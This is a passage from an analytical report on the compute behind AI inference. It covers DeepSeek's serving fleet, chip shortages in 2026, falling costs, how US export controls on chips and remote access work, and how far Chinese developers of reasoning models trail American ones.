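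Engineers can use the hardware more fully by processing other users' prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while decode waits on memory. They can also have a small draft model predict several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks all the predictions in one reading of its parameters. This can triple decode speed, but it doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall speedup is 1.6 to 2 times.

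Long contexts still slow inference with either method. At 128,000 tokens, the stored context for one user of Kimi K2.6 takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. At that length, going from 100 users to 870 cuts the data read per token by less than half, because most of the remaining data is context that users can't share. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million from prompts of 128,000. Making prompts 16 times as long therefore cuts output by a factor of 40, partly because prefill takes more work.

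A chain of thought also lengthens the context, because the model has to keep everything it has written. Suppose a question is 1,000 tokens long. The stored context averages 1,150 tokens during a 300-token answer and 3,500 tokens during a 5,000-token answer. The longer answer's context is about three times as large on average, and the chips have to hold it for about 17 times as long, so it takes up about 50 times as much memory, measured in gigabytes multiplied by seconds. A fleet limited by memory could handle only about a fiftieth as many such questions a day.

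DeepSeek designed its models around this problem. They store a compressed version of the context, which takes much less memory but more arithmetic to use. Kimi K2.6 uses the same technique. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) names memory capacity as one of the main limits of current hardware. DeepSeek also spreads each copy of its model across many servers, so the parameters take up little of each chip's memory and leave more for users' contexts.

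### One day on DeepSeek's servers

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, by the chip rental company Atlas Cloud, reprints them. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, and 278 servers at its peak. Over the day, it took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. DeepSeek reused a stored KV cache for 56% of the input tokens instead of calculating it again.

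Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. At that speed, the fleet had to generate about 93,000 answers at once to produce 168 billion tokens a day.

DeepSeek's figures also imply that it used about two fifths of its inference chips to process input, even though one of the two models it served was a reasoning model. Each server could process about 73,700 input tokens a second, including reused ones, or generate about 14,800 output tokens. At those rates, the day's input would have kept 95 servers busy and its output 131, for a total close to the average of 227.

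DeepSeek's figures are credible because outside engineers have reached similar speeds. The team behind SGLang, a free program for running language models, generated 22,300 tokens a second on each server of eight H100s (SGLang Team, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). That is about 50% faster than DeepSeek, but on somewhat different chips and with prompts of only 2,000 tokens. vLLM, a rival program, later reached 2,200 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's H200, compared with about 1,850 for DeepSeek's H800s.

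The fleet of 1,814 chips was almost as large as the cluster of 2,048 that trained V3, but that training finished in under two months, while the fleet has to keep running. Serving takes about 43,500 chip-hours a day. At that rate, it would match the chip time used for R1's reasoning training after three and a half days and pass that of V3's entire training run after 64 days.

The average of 1,814 chips is also lower because DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training at night, when fewer people asked questions. A company that only served users would have to own or rent enough chips for the peak, about 23% more than the average.

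### A fleet for a hundred million users

Suppose 100 million people each ask ten questions a day, which makes a billion answers. An ordinary chatbot might write 300 tokens per answer and a reasoning model 5,000. The table shows how many H800s each service would need at DeepSeek's speeds.

| | 300 tokens per answer | 5,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per day | 300 billion | 5 trillion |
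| H800s, with prompts of about 1,100 tokens | 3,200 | 33,000 |
| H800s, if prompts grow along with answers | – | 54,000 |
| Size compared with V3's training cluster | 1.6 times | 16 to 26 times |
| Rent per year at $2 per chip-hour | $57 million | $570 million to $950 million |

The higher figure is a multiple of DeepSeek's whole fleet. This assumes that users send 3.6 tokens for each one they receive, as DeepSeek's did, or about 18,000 tokens of prompt for every 5,000-token answer. People rarely type that much, but a long conversation or an attached document can easily reach that length. The lower figure keeps prompts the same length and increases only the output.

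Both figures are averages over the day. With DeepSeek's ratio of peak to average, the reasoning service would need 40,000 to 66,000 chips at its busiest. DeepSeek's average stored context was 4,989 tokens, so its speeds probably suit the long answers better than the short ones, and 3,200 chips is likely too many for the ordinary chatbot. The estimate also assumes a model of DeepSeek's size and users who will wait about four minutes for a long answer.

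Newer chips need much less space for the same job. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second, after allowing for inefficiencies seen in practice. At that rate, 5 trillion tokens a day would take 145 racks, or about 10,400 chips. A larger model would need more chips, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

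A big company could afford a fleet like this, and a paid subscription would easily cover the $6 to $10 per user per year. A free service is harder to fund. Even the lower annual rent in the table is nearly a hundred times the $5.9 million it cost to train V3 and R1.

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's fleet would have cost $87,072 a day to rent and brought in $562,027 a day if everyone had paid R1's full price. Real revenue was much lower, because V3 cost less than R1, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and its website and app were free.

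### How developers divide their chips

Developers use their chips for research and development as well as for serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's split between the two was roughly even in 2025, while research and development took the larger share in 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate of 44% for inference. In Scientific American's 2026 article *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, AI compute researcher Lennart Heim said recent reports put research and development at about 60%.

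Anthropic had a similar split in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion (60%) on research and development compute and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference. The inference figure is an indirect estimate, which Epoch AI calculated from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin.

Serving takes a large share of compute, but there is no clear sign that it is displacing other uses. By the SemiAnalysis estimates given earlier, serving gets at most 38% of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, compared with 55% for post-training.

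Much of post-training is also inference. If generating rollouts takes two thirds of post-training's chip time, as in the earlier illustration, these companies could be using about three quarters of their chips to generate text, either for users or for training. Memory bandwidth would then matter nearly as much in research as in serving.

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting each fleet into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak number of 8-bit operations a second. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how much of the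 company's compute DeepMind gets.

If OpenAI used half its compute to serve about a billion people, it had one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. The long-answer service in the table has one H800, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, for every 1,900 to 3,100 users. The estimates are close enough to suggest that the calculation is realistic, though OpenAI's users don't all ask for ten long answers a day, and its models and products differ from DeepSeek's.

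OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long it takes for chips to be installed after they are sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and the total is probably still below half with the frontier labs at Google and Meta included. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, image and video models, and systems that select the posts and ads people see.

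A leading developer can therefore expand for a while by outbidding others for chips that already exist. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their fleets could grow only as fast as manufacturers made new chips.

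Until a company gets more chips, using more of them for training leaves fewer for serving users. Transformer quotes an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that pretraining a model with 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI could hardly have done that without turning users away or stopping most of its experiments.

### Shortages in 2026

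In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowance would run out faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside programs from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, had said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Scientific American implies but doesn't establish that the aim was to save compute. If it was, Anthropic was short of chips and cut back on the thinking that makes reasoning models expensive to run.

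OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its programming tool, Codex, reached four million a week. Compute may not have been the only reason for closing Sora.

Prices are better evidence of a general shortage, because they don't depend on how well one company planned. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

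Heim thinks part of Anthropic's problem was forecasting. A company risks paying for idle chips if it builds too much, or turning customers away if it builds too little. He also notes that chip factories, memory makers and gas turbine manufacturers can't expand tenfold at short notice the way software companies are used to doing. He thinks companies could have raised prices to deal with the shortage, but preferred to ration use so that everyone could keep some access.

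By the end of the year, the signs were mixed. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) describes OpenAI's spending accelerating sharply in the second half of 2026. But The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Both can be true, since a developer may be short of the newest chips in large connected blocks while smaller firms struggle to rent out the chips they have.

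### Falling costs

These fleets could all be smaller if users were content with what models could do last year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

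In their main example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. This drop was unusually steep, since at 13-fold a year the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

Other estimates vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found a 24.5-fold yearly decline on the MATH 500 mathematics test, but only about a threefold decline on the 2024 AIME. Epoch AI's rougher estimate from February, five- to tenfold, lies between them. All the estimates show a decline, but a company planning a fleet several years ahead would get very different answers from a threefold yearly decline than from a 13-fold one.

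The cost also falls more slowly as an ability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profits rather than from using fewer chips.

One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that prices may also be low because investors are covering the losses. That explanation fits OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, better than it fits Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, nearly twice what it spent on all its compute, including research. With revenue that far above compute spending, a subsidy can't explain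 most of a 13-fold yearly fall in prices.

If the 13-fold yearly fall came entirely from needing fewer chips, the 54,000-chip fleet would shrink to about 4,200 chips after one year and about 320 after two. These estimates are too optimistic, because part of the fall comes from lower margins and cheaper chips, and models that do well on benchmarks can do worse in real work. Still, a developer with few chips could offer many people something close to the best model of two years before.

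### Where the savings went

The leading companies are spending more on compute rather than using the savings to run fewer chips. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was nearly $40 billion. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year while spending rises fourfold, a company could buy about 50 times as much of that ability as it could the year before. Customers are unlikely to want that much more of the same ability, and developers have put much of the extra capacity into stronger models and longer tasks.

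The number of tokens processed has grown faster than chips' capacity to produce them. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second in early 2026, counting both input and output, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 5 billion a second worldwide. Both totals had risen about tenfold in a year, while the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

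Demand for chips has grown more slowly than these token totals. Many of the tokens are input, which takes less chip time to process, especially when a company can reuse a stored cache. Some tokens probably come from small models, such as those that summarise search results. Providers can process so many more tokens partly because smaller models can now do what once took large ones.

Most of a tenfold rise in token use would have to come from each person using more tokens. OpenAI already has about a billion users, and ten times that number would exceed the world's population. Programming agents use many tokens because they read files, write code, run tests and try again, processing a long context at every step. The average request to a programming agent contains about 25,000 input tokens, compared with about 6,000 for requests in general.

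Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this comes to about a million output tokens per person per day, 20 times as many as the user in the earlier example who asks for ten long answers. At that rate, five million people would generate as many tokens as the service for 100 million users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for around 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7.

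AI developers now also use their own agents heavily. The value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last long, but it makes inference part of the cost of research even before anyone trains a new model.

Supply has also sped up, at least for this kind of work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' total arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it also counts memory and the links between chips, so a fleet's size in H100-equivalents can understate how many agents it can run. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than half the tenfold growth in tokens, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

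Epoch AI expected in May that large models would become more expensive to use as a result, and that most people would move to smaller ones. Companies would keep the largest models for work such as programming, where better answers are worth a high price. Everyday users might not lose much, because by then the smaller models would be about as good as the large ones they used before.

Developers are planning for demand to keep growing. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Based on Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing, Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) puts the company's planned compute spending at up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*)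 puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

These plans could prove too large. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents the world could run at once on the chips that manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. They estimated 33 million to 171 million agents with the most capable models (range as given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*) and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. Because agents can run around the clock, even the lower of these estimates would equal the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

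If only a fifth of that compute were used for paid work at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it continued to grow fivefold a year. If costs keep falling as fast as Roodman and Bye found, prices will probably fall too, and companies would have to find several times more work for their agents to earn the same revenue. If they can't find enough work, some of the chips will sit idle.

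## Do export controls restrict the chips that reasoning models need?

US export controls restrict chips mainly based on how fast they do arithmetic. Arithmetic speed is a good guide to a chip's usefulness for pretraining but a poor guide to how fast it can generate tokens. In 2024 Nvidia could therefore sell China the H20, which was far too slow for a large pretraining run but generated a single answer faster than the banned H100. The US government has since added memory speed to the rules, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

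### How the rules measure a chip

The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H100 does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

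The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the test for links and restricted any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. For weaker chips, the rule also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large restricted chip with several small ones.

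Total processing performance (TPP) is a good measure of a chip's usefulness for pretraining, where a chip with half the TPP takes about twice as long to do the same work. Token generation depends more on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 export rule did not limit.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside the 2023 limits. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the density limits get stricter. A chip with that TPP needs a licence if its density is 3.2 or more, and the H20's is about 2.9. To stay within the limits, Nvidia held the H20 to 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but gave it more and faster memory. The table compares it with the H100 and the H200, a later version with better memory.

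| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB per second | Restricted since 2022 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 and has a 25% shorter delay between tokens when it serves few users at once. The 20% gain is about what one would expect from the H20's memory bandwidth, which is 18% higher than the H100's (4.0 versus 3.4 terabytes per second).

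The advantage disappears with many users, because arithmetic becomes the limit much sooner on an H20. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service kept about 95 servers busy processing input and 131 generating output. Processing input depends on arithmetic, so H20s, at 15% of the speed, would have needed about 630 servers for it. Generating the output would have taken about 111 H20 servers if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The total is around 740 servers, more than three times what DeepSeek used.

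Even 111 servers is optimistic. Each of DeepSeek's chips generated about 1,850 tokens a second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that takes 137 trillion operations a second, nearly half the H20's peak, not counting the extra arithmetic that DeepSeek's compressed context requires. So the H20 is a good inference chip for its TPP, but it is not generally better than an H100 at serving a popular model.

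The H20 suits RL rollouts better than pretraining, because rollouts usually have little input to process and a long context to read. A company could generate rollouts on H20s and keep its older H800s for updating the model. The H20 is a poor choice for pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took two months on 2,048 H800s and would take about a year on the same number of H20s.

Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them probably went to China. A million H20s can do as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, but they have the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million. Measuring China's chips by TPP would therefore miss most of their value for generating text.

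### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory next to the processor in all three of these chips. The restriction applies to separate stacks, which Chinese manufacturers need for their own AI chips, but not to memory already built into a finished Nvidia processor, so H20 sales continued.

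Nvidia's sales of the H20 to China stopped in April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. That summer, the government said it would grant the licences.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations on 15 January. Until then, officials' default was to refuse licences for such sales. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

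The rules for finished chips now include a memory limit, but the government set it high enough that the H200 falls within it. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, which makes it better for every use described so far. If the government grants many licences, Chinese developers will get a chip that is strong at both pretraining and inference.

The conditions limit a chip's exports to China and Macau to half of its shipments for use in the United States, measured by total computing power. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 100,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify this way because it would have no American sales. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter has to show that Chinese orders will not delay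 American ones.

Each licence still requires a separate decision, so the policy alone does not show how many H200s Chinese companies have received. The Bureau did not list this policy among the changes in its November 2026 rule, which suggests that exporters can still apply on the same terms.

The policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal remains for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes January's events as mixed signals, because Congress was moving to limit Chinese access to rented chips just as the administration reopened sales of the H200.

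### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips that they could not buy. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The Commerce Department repeated this rule in guidance in May 2026, after questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through operations in places like Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company without selling it any.

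The Bureau said in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to those opinions. The Biden administration took limited steps toward restricting cloud access in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

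A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap. The government said it aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the official term for AI in such rules). The rule itself, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

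"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator can also need a licence long after its chips arrived if it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold.

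Operators that already provided this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The government will judge applications case by case.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

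### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. The H800 has the same TPP, so DeepSeek's published figures show what a Chinese company could do with that many chips.

| Job | H800 chip-hours | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning training | 147,000 | 8 days |
| V3's full training | 2.8 million | 5 months |
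| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's efficiency | 85 million | 13 years |

The threshold is therefore low for frontier training, but some other training falls below it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s, or 8.1 million TPP, so a foreign data centre could still rent out a cluster of that size without a licence. It would need a licence to rent out a cluster like V3's, which had 2,048 chips and 32 million TPP.

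Used for serving, 760 chips would be about two fifths of DeepSeek's average fleet in early 2025. They could serve between 1.4 million and 2.3 million users who each ask for ten long answers a day, as in the earlier example. That capacity is too small for a leading consumer service but would be plenty for a business product with a few hundred thousand customers.

With newer chips, the threshold is about 300 Nvidia GB200s, or four full racks. At Epoch AI's estimated speed for Kimi K2.6, four racks could serve nearly three million such users.

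The Biden administration's unenforced rule would have let most foreign buyers, though not Chinese ones, import chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small amounts of compute, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold.

The threshold counts TPP and, like the older chip limits, ignores memory speed. It would take about 5,000 H20s to reach 12,000,000 TPP, and together they would read memory about eight times as fast as 760 H100s, which have roughly the same total TPP. The new rule may not cover H20s in foreign data centres, since it applies to chips on the existing control list and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay off that list. This matters little while Nvidia sells the H20 only in China, but it could matter more if a future chip combined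 modest arithmetic performance with very fast memory.

### Training, inference and finished answers

The rule treats inference as strictly as training. Its summary focuses on stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models, but its background section refers to computing power for "training or running" them. The only type of use it exempts is commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to answer users' questions, its supplier needs a licence, just as it would for a training run.

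The way the rule counts sites makes it stricter in practice on pretraining than on serving users. A company might avoid the threshold by splitting a service for users across separate data centres, but it cannot do this with a pretraining run. Three unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, could together have handled DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025, even at its peak.

Whether that would be legal depends on what counts as a link between sites. If the Chinese customer's own software sent each question to the least busy site, the sites would be balancing a workload, but they might not share resources or replicate data "as a unified whole". RL sites would be harder to keep separate because they constantly exchange models and rollouts with a central cluster. Morrison Foerster expects operators with several sites to consider separating Chinese customers' compute from other customers',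 and lists how to count multiple sites together as a key issue for public comments.

A Chinese company can also buy answers from an American developer's model by sending it questions through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The regulation covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which more naturally describes renting chips than buying answers, because an API customer cannot load its own model onto the seller's chips or choose what programs they run. On a broad reading, the phrase could also include answers, since a chip has to generate each one.

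API sales are probably outside the November rule, though its wording leaves room for the opposite view. The Bureau has long held that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it receives no export. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. The H200 policy separately bars buyers from giving military users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, so the Bureau can evidently write a restriction on model access when it intends to.

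Few customers would reach the threshold through an API, because 760 chips generate about 70 billion tokens a day at DeepSeek's speeds. A seller might come closer if it had to add together all its Chinese customers' usage at one data centre.

### What the rules still miss

The controls now restrict the final training run more reliably than a developer's other two uses of compute. Outside China, a company renting out chips can hardly mistake a run near the frontier for something else, and such a run would far exceed the threshold. Inside China, a developer would need licensed H200s, chips it bought before the rules changed, Chinese-made chips or smuggled ones.

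Research is easier to divide among sites that each stay below 760 chips, but a serious research programme needs many chips in total. MiniMax's research compute budget of $141 million would rent about 8,000 H800s for a year at $2 an hour each, more than ten times the threshold. Spreading them over a dozen unrelated suppliers is possible but awkward, and each supplier has to check who ultimately owns its customers.

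Developers have the most ways around the rule when serving models. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. If a Singaporean company runs such a model on its own chips for its own customers, the model still reaches users, but the company is not obviously providing compute to or for the Chinese developer. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models overseas. Since the rule covers inference, that would be odd unless inference abroad is easier than training to split up, license or leave to other companies.

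The November rule concerns exports and overseas data centres, so it leaves another gap for chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. Gear Live reports the objection that the Bureau traditionally regulates the movement of goods, and a remote login doesn't move any. The new rule partly avoids this objection by controlling the chips and what their owners do with them, instead of the login. This approach works best for chips that have not yet been exported. Its legal footing is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only changed its customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

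Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 13 January 2026. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still awaiting a vote there in the summer. In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation.

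Enforcement against existing services depends on the threat that operators who miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This matters much more to a company planning to buy more American chips than to one that has all it needs. The government has also said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions.

None of this helps with chips already smuggled into China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

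The estimate rests partly on private data and partly on public trade statistics, in which China records far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records shipping there. Such mismatches are common, and some of the servers are ordinary ones that need no licence. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. This is far fewer than a million, but nearly 300 times as many as the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

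## What have chip limits done to Chinese developers of reasoning models?

Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones, but since R1 they have generally stayed within months of the best American models. This is some evidence that RL and longer thinking have freed AI from the need for large amounts of compute. There is also some evidence that compute is still the limit, which would cause Chinese developers to fall behind, ration their services or delay their models. In November 2026, signs of a shortage appeared at five of the best-known Chinese companies.

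### Months behind the frontier

R1 came about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and Chinese developers have continued to release models quickly since then. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to 陳's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026). Tencent rebuilt the infrastructure for its Hunyuan models in February 2026. It then released a new version about every two months, according to 卫夕指北's *小微日活3000万* (2026).

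Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would still be within that range.

Seven months is a small gap for companies with far fewer chips, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. MIRI's research on catching up found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls at least 16-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model after t years, where 16ᵗ = 6:

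t = ln 6 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.65 years, or about eight months

So a developer that is short of compute but can learn from the leaders might trail by about as much as Epoch AI observed. The close match is partly luck. The one-sixth figure compares the two countries' total compute, and no company trains with all of its country's chips. Also, if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, as earlier research on pretraining suggested, the same shortage would mean a lag of 20 months.

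Chinese developers also had more foreign chips than one might expect from the export rules. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800s, and others used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3. K3 is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot could have built with only the chips available in China.

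Some of the progress may also have come from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic said that nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. It tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. If Anthropic is right, these companies saved compute partly by using answers from models that American developers had already paid to train.

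### The shortages of November 2026

The table lists the main reports from that month. Two of the five cases concern serving customers and three concern new models.

| Company | What changed | Main use affected | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | New limits on free users | Serving | Users, from notices in the app |
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan model will take longer | Training | Tencent's president, to analysts |
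| Alibaba | Cloud growth may slow from 53% to 30–45% | Serving | Alibaba's chief executive, to analysts |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Training | Reuters, from unnamed sources |
| Moonshot | Gap between major models may grow from six months to a year or more | Training and possibly research | Reuters, from unnamed sources |

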